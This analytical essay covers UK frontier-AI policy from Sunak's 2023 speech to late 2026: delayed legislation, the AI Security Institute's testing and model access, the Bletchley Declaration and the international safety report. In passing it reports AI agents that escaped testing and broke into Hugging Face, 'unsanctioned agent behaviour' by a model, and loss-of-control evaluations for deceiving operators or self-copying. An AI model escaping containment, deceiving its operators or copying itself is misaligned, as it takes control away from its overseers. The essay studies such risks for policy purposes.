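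Labour repeated the promise in its 2024 manifesto, which proposed binding regulation for the "handful of companies" behind the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not include an AI bill. Kyle, by now the minister responsible, said in November 2024 that a law would come within a year. By early 2025 ministers had reportedly postponed it to align with the Trump administration, which opposed such rules. That summer Kyle was planning a wider bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament. He moved to another department in September 2025, before the bill appeared.

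These delays were due mainly to the attitude of the United States, a bitter dispute about copyright, and the government's hopes for economic growth. Ignorance had little to do with any of them, since Britain's testers learned a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

By 2026 ministers were making a different argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in February, Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". A hospital that uses AI would answer to the health regulator, for example, and a bank to the financial one. Asked in the Commons in May how he would ensure responsible development, Narayan cited the AI Security Institute, a growing industry of private auditors, and again regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July a minister told the House of Lords that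 the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, 2026).

Regulation at the point of use suits most software, and it doesn't require lawmakers to understand how a model works inside. But it can't address harm that a model causes before anyone uses it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI, so no hospital or bank regulator had authority over them.

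### The position in late 2026

On 4 September 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan, newly promoted to minister for AI, to ask for an update on the escaped agents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan gave Parliament a long statement (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He announced no bill on frontier AI, but listed £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, new guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services such as health and energy.

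Two details in Narayan's statement weaken the old argument that governments understand AI too little to regulate it. He told MPs that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If so, officials already knew of practices worth requiring of developers. He also said that every organisation the agents had affected met its own country's cyber-security standards, which suggests that stricter rules for the victims won't be enough. Both points support placing a duty on the companies that run the agents. In Narayan's defence, he expected the techniques for containing agents to keep changing, so a law that listed them would soon be out of date. A law could instead require developers to follow the current official guidance.

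The next day the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government would not back it but was "exploring" narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan answered the demand for a ban by claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that the minister was "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).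 A developer can lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has licensed, and if it copies without permission, the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owners. A shortage of British data centres also doesn't protect Britain from models trained abroad.

In October Narayan sounded firmer and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

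On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill, with the details to follow in secondary legislation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith argued that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. An AI company could come within the law if, for example, an energy supplier relied on its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Companies would report near misses only if they chose to. Miller works for a security firm that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want stricter rules, but a government trying to understand a new risk would want to hear about near misses.

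Smith's complaint about procedure is hard to answer. Ministers introduced the clause at the last stage that allowed substantial changes, and she expected Parliament to have about one day to examine it. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, later asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. The clause was a small example of what Sunak had warned against three years earlier, when he asked for time so that the government would not write laws for things it did not understand.

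The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for a full law on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model or halt its release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would be able to pause risky training and block a release, while ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

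The separation answers part of Sunak's argument, because scientists could keep learning from the companies by invitation while another body issued the orders. It doesn't remove the problem of jurisdiction, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, as the committee acknowledged. A British regulator could ban a model from the British market, but British companies and hospitals would then have to do without it.

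Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He had conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improved, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). He told the MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" because AI might soon build better AI without human involvement.

His remedies were close to Sunak's. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber bill, but he did not announce a law on frontier AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. His main hope was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign in November 2027, four years after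 Bletchley. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that President Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails.

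## The promise of an AI Safety Institute

Sunak offered the Royal Society audience a plan for an AI safety institute instead of a law. He said the institute would "carefully examine, evaluate, and test new types of AI" so that the government understood what each new model could do. It would look at every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, and Britain would make its work available to the world. He said the public should have "peace of mind" because Britain was developing the most advanced protections for AI of any country.

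That last step was premature. Sunak had announced an institute to test AI models, but he had not given it any power over the companies that built them, and it could find a danger without being able to make a company fix it.

Sunak based his case for government testing on national security and the state's legitimacy. He also argued that developers were competing to build the best models "quickest", and that even they did not always know what a model might become capable of.

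The national security reason is the best of these. A tester has to know how nerve agents are made to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making them would work, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, likewise says that such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". But this reason applies only to weapons and some kinds of hacking, and a university can test a model for bias as well as the government can.

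The developers' incentives justify an independent tester, though not necessarily a public one. Ministers added that companies had no common testing standard and that outsiders could not verify their results. A private auditor could fix both problems, but an auditor paid by developers would share some of their incentives, so public funding is an advantage.

The appeal to legitimacy supports more than Sunak proposed. A state needs legitimacy to forbid something, but the institute would have no power to do that. It would run tests, which nobody needs legitimacy to do.

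### From taskforce to institute

The institute opened on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit and a week after the speech. The government could move so fast because it already had the staff. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute, with Ian Hogarth still its chair and the same external advisers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute had a clearer purpose than the taskforce because the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT.

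Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding paper. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The third could fill a gap, because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other about the dangers they find. A public body that they all trust could pass on a warning.

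The UK government expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- abilities that would help an attacker, such as knowledge of biology or skill at hacking;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and psychological harm;
- the strength of a model's safeguards, and of the security around the model itself;
- abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving operators, copying itself or adapting when people try to intervene.

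This matched the breadth of the speech, but the limits were new. The institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not declare any system "safe". Its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests.

Ministers were right not to promise certificates of safety, because it is much easier to show by testing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something. But suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 0.003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about three attempts in 1,000 would succeed. If users made a million similar attempts, up to about 3,000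 might work.

Even that assumes users would try the same things as the testers. Someone with more time or a better method might find abilities in a model that the testers missed. The founding paper, published a week after the speech, is less reassuring than Sunak was on this point. It calls the problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and lists it among those the institute might research.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

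On the afternoon of the launch, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies reached an agreement on testing, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had attended the summit but was not among the countries in the agreement.

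The press made the agreement sound firmer than it was. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) has "commit" in its headline, though the article calls the agreement non-binding. In the agreement's text, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and acknowledged that it was critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously before and after release. But no company committed to handing over a model, and the text contains no deadline, no list of tests and no consequence for a company that refuses.

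The text also divides the work by country, which attracted little attention at the time but matters a good deal now. Governments accepted an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the job therefore fell to the US government, because most of the companies in the room were American. The main exception for Britain was Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner. Britain could expect to receive the results of US evaluations, because governments planned to share them with countries where companies would deploy the model, but only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

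Another clause of the Bletchley text preserved each country's responsibility to protect its citizens from models in use there, so Britain had given nothing up by signing. Still, the White House could have quoted the text to support its 2026 request to examine American models before British officials saw them.

The UK Government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving safety "solely with the companies". As a description of what the participants intended, that is fair. The companies were certainly friendly. In the press release for the launch, executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all welcomed the institute, but none of them mentioned giving it a model before release. (The German government was more reserved and said it was "interestedly taking notice".)

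### "World's first" and best funded

Sunak called his institute the world's first, and he did announce it first. But *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kamala Harris, the American vice president, announced a US institute on 1 November, a day before the British one opened. The British press release the next day described the institute as the world's first and also reported a partnership with the American one. The order of the two launches hardly matters, because the British team had already been working since the summer as the taskforce.

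Sunak also said that the £100 million for the taskforce was more than any other country spent on AI safety. Neither he nor the founding paper, which repeats the claim, gave a figure for any other country. The claim has held up well as a comparison between testing institutes, but it may not hold for government research as a whole, which is hard to count. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article in an Indian business newspaper, puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American counterpart's at $10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, Britain spends more than eight times as much.

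The founding paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour cancelled Sunak's supercomputer but kept the institute. Mint reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025. This must cover several years, since at £66 million a year it would last more than three and a half years.

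In October 2026 the government added £120 million in the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* counts this as part of a package for AI security worth more than £415 million, and calls it "a welcome win". techUK represents the technology industry and had lobbied for the increase. The lobbying doesn't prove that the institute is weak, because although companies seldom seek more funding for a body they fear, they also benefit when a competent outsider finds their mistakes before the public does.

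### Which models the institute got to see

Sunak's claim about access was the least accurate of his boasts. He said that AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". In June, DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) had reported a promise of access from the three companies, despite its headline. A week after Sunak's speech, the institute's founding paper still described access as something companies "had pledged" to the taskforce, and said that the government "will seek" the same for the institute. Some access may already have begun, but the government's paper did not claim that it had.

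The pledge was slow to produce results. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have let the institute test anything before release; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The companies had practical reasons to hesitate. Developers often finish a model only shortly before they launch it, so they can lose a month's lead over a rival if testing takes a month. If they agreed to British tests, other countries might ask for their own.

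Cooperation improved within months, though it remained uneven. These examples give an idea of the pattern:

| Model | Released | Institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Before release |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | Only after release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Before release |
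| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026, to approved partners | None before release |

Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative developer in early 2024, but a year later it was the one that released a leading model before sharing it. In August 2025, politicians including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, signed an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment to safety testing. They could do little else, because the company had broken no law.

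Anthropic's decision in September 2026 was more serious. The company let American testing organisations, but not the British institute, examine Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. IT Pro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. That can't be quite right if Politico's account of 2024 was accurate, but it was the first known break in an arrangement that had lasted about two years.

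Part of the explanation emerged on 24 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organisations, so it isn't certain that the request was the reason.

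The American argument had some merit, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American government systems too, and a government may reasonably want to repair those flaws before anyone else has the model. But for the institute, a delay can be as bad as a refusal, because a test that finishes after the model's release can't influence the release decision.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that they could still examine models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". His argument is a good one if the purpose is to learn what the newest generation of AI can do, since rival models tend to reach similar levels within months. But it is weak on safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testing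 OpenAI's filters reveals nothing about Anthropic's.

The United States reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day the British government said the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models (WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the American request and the report of its withdrawal. The institute waited almost six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

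Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Three years earlier, Sunak had called Britain's access unique and treated it as settled.

### From safety to security

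In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He announced this at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. The renamed institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech.

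In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian describes this as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting AI-related threats and crime. A new team would study criminal misuse.

The word "security" also changed meaning. In the founding paper it meant protecting AI systems from people who attack, steal or tamper with them, but under the new name it meant protecting the country from AI itself and from people who use it to cause harm.

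The change affected work on bias most, although Sunak had expressly included bias among the risks the institute would explore. A biased hiring program can do a great deal of harm without threatening national security, so it has no obvious place in the new remit. There is a case for dropping bias, because the institute has a limited number of specialists, and universities and existing regulators can study bias but few of them can test an AI model's advice on nerve agents. But Sunak had promised the public one body that would look at everything, and the institute no longer planned to do that after 2025.

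The institute's research changed less than its new name suggests. It still studied social effects. In December 2025 its researchers reported that training a language model to persuade people made it up to 51% more persuasive on political issues but less accurate. The institute also found that nearly a tenth of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. It continued to work on loss of control, and in 2026 it published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is close to the aim of minimising surprise in Donelan's paper. It has also moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, nearer to the prime minister.

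### What it can do without legal powers

The institute can hire good people, which is hard for a government. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute pays technical experts about double normal civil service salaries by counting the cost as research and development, under capital spending. It also has a blanket approval that speeds up recruitment. In 2023 Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher in the whole department. By the end of 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 leading models.

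It can also work quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within six days the institute published the results of its cyber tests. Two days after that, the government wrote to business leaders about the danger and what to do about it. Farrell thinks few governments have reacted so fast to a new model. This is the early warning hoped for in the founding paper. But Anthropic itself decided not to release the model to the public, and nobody in the British government could have made that decision for the company.

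Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers fixed some serious weaknesses before launch, including ones that might have helped someone make a biological weapon. This directly benefited the public and needed no law, because developers usually want to fix embarrassing flaws they learn about in private. The count is harder to interpret because it leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody found.

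The institute has partly kept Sunak's promise to share its work with the world. It gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on models, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The institute has been less open about results. In its first published evaluations, in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. It has since published results for named models such as Mythos Preview. There are good reasons for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would help people make one, but there is less reason to hide which company's safeguards are weak.

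The institute can only ask for everything else it needs. How well it can test a model depends largely on how much access the developer gives it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that testers who can only observe a model's behaviour, without knowing what data it was trained on, will find it very hard to tell whether it has unforeseen dangerous abilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November 2026 that a voluntary system also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

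An institute that needs developers' permission to test their systems also has a reason to avoid criticising them. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. The AI Safety Institute has shown some independence by reporting that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But Sunak wanted a public tester on the grounds that developers' incentives distort their own tests, and his voluntary design allowed some of those incentives to influence the public tests too.

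The institute can still get a prime minister's attention. De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham at the end of November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the same week Burnham pledged to take personal charge of the subject. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took this letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

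Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help private British firms that test and certify AI, an industry they say has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. This partly supports Sunak's claim that a lead in safety would bring in work, though banks and hospitals would be paying people to check their AI systems even without the institute. They also propose research into how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, which would be useful with or without White House approval.

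A legal right to examine models would close some of these gaps. It would have given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on time, because Google does too much business in Britain to ignore the law. It would have helped less with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic might have had to choose between obeying a British statute and following a request from its own government. The most Britain could have done was to keep the model off the British market, where Anthropic wasn't selling it.

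## What the speech proposed for the Bletchley summit

Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain could not deal with AI alone because it "does not respect borders". He wanted the countries meeting at Bletchley to agree on a statement about the risks, set up a panel of experts and work more closely with AI companies. He also defended his decision to invite China. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed success on all three proposals and on the invitation to China. The claim mostly holds up, although the statement was milder than his speech and the panel became something he had not described.

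### The first international statement

Sunak said that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not work together without one, so he would "push hard" for a joint statement. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration six days later, on 1 November, the opening day of the summit. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported that 28 countries and the European Union had signed it, including the United States and China. The declaration is about 1,300 words long, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).

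A text like that takes longer than a morning to negotiate. Officials must have agreed on most of it before the delegates arrived, so Sunak was probably promising to push for something that was nearly finished.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers much the same dangers as the speech, in cooler language:

| Sunak, 26 October | The Declaration, 1 November |
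|---|---|
| AI could make "chemical or biological weapons" easier to build | Special concern about "biotechnology" |
| Terrorists could spread "fear and destruction" | "Intentional misuse", with no mention of terrorists |
| Criminals could use AI for "cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud, or even child sexual abuse" | Special concern about "cybersecurity", and about AI that may "amplify" disinformation |
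| Humanity could "lose control of AI completely" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "The risk of extinction from AI" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

The declaration signed at Bletchley did not mention extinction or superintelligence, both of which Sunak had raised in his speech. This was to be expected, since he spoke only for himself at the Royal Society, while the declaration needed wording that the most reluctant of 28 governments would accept. The omission also mattered little, because his own officials had offered little evidence for a particular path to extinction. The declaration was still new in that the American and Chinese governments had signed the same sentence about losing control of AI.

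The Bletchley Declaration also covered ordinary harms at much greater length than Sunak had. He mentioned "social harms like bias and misinformation" in half a sentence about his institute. The declaration spent a paragraph on human rights, fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns, and called all of them "critically important".

The Bletchley Declaration includes two of Sunak's ideas almost unchanged. One was that nobody fully understands what these models can do. He had used this as a reason not to write laws yet, whereas the declaration uses it to explain why the risks are hard to predict and why research is urgent. The other was his preference for light rules. The declaration says countries "should consider the importance of" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, wording close to the title of Britain's own white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

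The Declaration commits its signatories to very little. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the pledge to act. Sunak had said that leaders had a responsibility to take the risks seriously "and to act", but the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

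Sunak's claim that the Bletchley statement was the "first ever" international statement on the risks also needs qualifying. On 30 October the G7 group of rich democracies had published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, asking them to look for risks such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Bletchley was first if the statement has to include China, or if governments have to describe the risks rather than tell companies how to manage them.

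### An expert panel like the climate one

Sunak proposed that the countries and organisations at the summit nominate the members of a "truly global expert panel" to publish a report on the state of AI science. He said the panel should be inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A week earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had already argued in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

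The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the climate panel in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. As the IPCC (2024) explains in its fact sheets, an assessment goes through several stages:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the member governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment the IPCC selected 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, roughly one in four.
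2. The scientists, who are volunteers, assess the published research and use defined terms to express how certain they are of each finding.
3. Thousands of other experts review the drafts.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, until they agree on all of it. They accept the full report without discussing each line.

The last stage slows the panel down because a government that dislikes a sentence can hold out for a weaker one, although the scientists are there to make sure that changes match the underlying report. It also gives the panel its authority, because governments accept the findings and a minister who helped to approve a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards. The panel describes what different policies would do but doesn't recommend any.

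Sunak proposed that experts nominated by countries write a report on the state of AI science, but the plan changed within a week. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), published on the last day of the summit, announced that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, with support from a group of academics. The countries at the summit gave the report its mandate, but their nominees would sit on an advisory panel rather than write it. Britain would provide the secretariat.

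Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community" had agreed to this. The actual list had 29 countries and the EU, which is the Declaration's list plus Mexico.

The government gave no reason for the change, but it probably wanted to save time. It wanted a report before the next summit, six months away, and electing officers for a new international body could have taken that long. Bengio's team met the deadline with an interim version in May 2024. By then the report had been renamed the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and had an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The first full edition came out in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and the second in February 2026.

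The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change completed six assessments between 1988 and 2023, about one every six years. At that rate, a panel founded at Bletchley would report in 2029. Even a yearly report proved too slow, so Bengio's team issued two updates between its first and second editions.

The report's scope has changed over time. In 2023 Britain wanted a narrow review of research on frontier models. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) returned to "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

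| | Climate panel | AI safety report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments taking part | 195 | 29, with the EU, OECD and UN |
| Leadership | Bureau elected by governments | Chair originally commissioned by Britain |
| Writers | Hundreds of volunteers | A team of more than 30 |
| Governments' say over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment, and the writers decide |
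| Time between editions | Almost six years | About one year |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Bengio's report and the climate panel's reports both summarise published research, go through outside review as drafts and stop short of giving advice. Bengio's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who publicly disagree about how seriously to take the risk of extinction. The climate panel also looks for that kind of range. AI companies comment on drafts of Bengio's report too, but they cannot insist on changes.

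The comparison fails on authority. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so ministers can ignore its findings without going back on anything they signed. The report is also still formally British, with Crown copyright and a secretariat shared between the AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute, Mila.

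This weakness turned out to be useful. The United States supported the 2025 edition but is not on the list of countries in the 2026 one. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. If governments had had to approve the summary line by line, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, could have delayed or weakened it. Instead, the report lost one country's support and came out on time. Because the subject changes so fast and governments are so divided, Britain's makeshift arrangement was probably better than what Sunak asked for.

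The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the body closest to the "truly global" panel Sunak proposed. It has 40 members, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, compared the preliminary report to "an IPCC for AI". The panel deals with far more than safety, including farming, education and culture.

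Both of Bengio's groups have since commented on Sunak's argument for waiting. According to The Indian Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the UN panel warned that governments that wait for complete scientific certainty may respond only after serious harm has happened. Bengio and colleagues called this the "evidence dilemma" and added that governments that act too early can get stuck with rules that don't work. At the Royal Society, Sunak applied the first concern to research and testing and the second to legislation.

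### Closer work with the companies

Sunak's "ultimate goal" was for governments and their partners to make sure that AI systems were safe before their release. The summit's main result on this was the voluntary testing agreement of 2 November. An earlier result came on 27 October, the day after the speech, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies and the government published a guide to good practice for developers. The speech had no part in the companies' policies, which take longer than a day to write. In a statement to Parliament, a minister credited the government's encouragement in the run-up to the summit.

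Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, heard companies present their policies at Bletchley and said it was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". Sunak had used the same image, but she used it to say that voluntary policies were "not good enough".

Others at the summit also went further than he had. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several proposals that participants put off to later meetings:

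- Governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, at least above a certain level of capability.
- They might test models early in training as well as before and after release.
- AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch".
- Voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course.

The off-switch is the least realistic proposal, because no engineer can promise that it would never fail. The presumption of danger is the most interesting, because it is the opposite of Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation. "Multiple participants" raised the last proposal, and on the same day Sunak told reporters that binding requirements would probably be necessary. The discussion may have changed his mind, though he could equally have held that view already.

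### China's invitation

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had confirmed in September that Britain had invited China, so Sunak was defending a decision that was already public. "There can be no serious strategy for AI", he said, without "at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers. China was second only to the United States in AI, and an agreement without it would leave out much of the world's AI development.

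Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that week and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and national security, and that nobody should expect it to keep its agreements.

Truss had a reasonable point about trust, but it mattered less for this summit than for an arms treaty. A government can't cheat much on a statement that AI has risks, and attendance didn't give Chinese officials access to anyone's models. A better objection is that a text has to be acceptable to everybody who signs it. The Declaration affirms human rights in general terms and does not mention surveillance by governments, which was one of Truss's main worries. China's presence may be part of the reason, though other governments at the summit might have objected too.

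When Sunak gave the speech, it wasn't certain that China would attend, and ministers would say only that they expected it to. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke on the first day. It also signed the Declaration.

Sunak told the summit that some had said Britain shouldn't invite China, and others that it could never get an agreement, and that "both were wrong". He was right about the second group. But the first group had argued that China's word was worth little, and the declaration contained too few obligations to test that claim. Sunak also distinguished China from the "like-minded governments" he credited with the testing agreement. China could help describe the risks, but it had no part in the plan for examining models.

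China later nominated a member to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. The United States declined to support that edition.

### How far the speech set the agenda

In the Chair's Summary, British officials wrote that Sunak's speech had "framed the Summit discussion". The dates make that hard to accept. On 4 September, more than seven weeks before the speech, the UK government had published five objectives:

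- a shared understanding of the risks and the need for action;
- a process for international collaboration;
- safety measures for individual organisations;
- joint research, including ways to evaluate models;
- a demonstration of how safe AI could be used for good.

Ministers said at the time that these would "frame the discussion", the very thing that officials later credited to the speech.

On 25 September the UK Government published an introduction to the summit for participants. The updated version limited the summit's focus to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies. The programme of 16 October listed four discussions of risk for the first day: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of using frontier AI in society. Four more covered what developers, national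 governments, the international community and scientists should do.

Sunak's warnings followed this plan closely. He started with misuse, went on to loss of control and later turned to "AI for good", a phrase already in the programme. He was explaining an agenda that his officials had settled with other governments, companies and researchers over two months. The UK Government thanked the people it had consulted for helping to shape the discussions.

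Sunak's main addition was the expert panel, which appears in neither the summit's objectives nor its programme. Both allowed for one, since a "shared understanding" needs a source, but the speech proposed it explicitly. The panel became the summit's most durable result apart from the AI Safety Institute.

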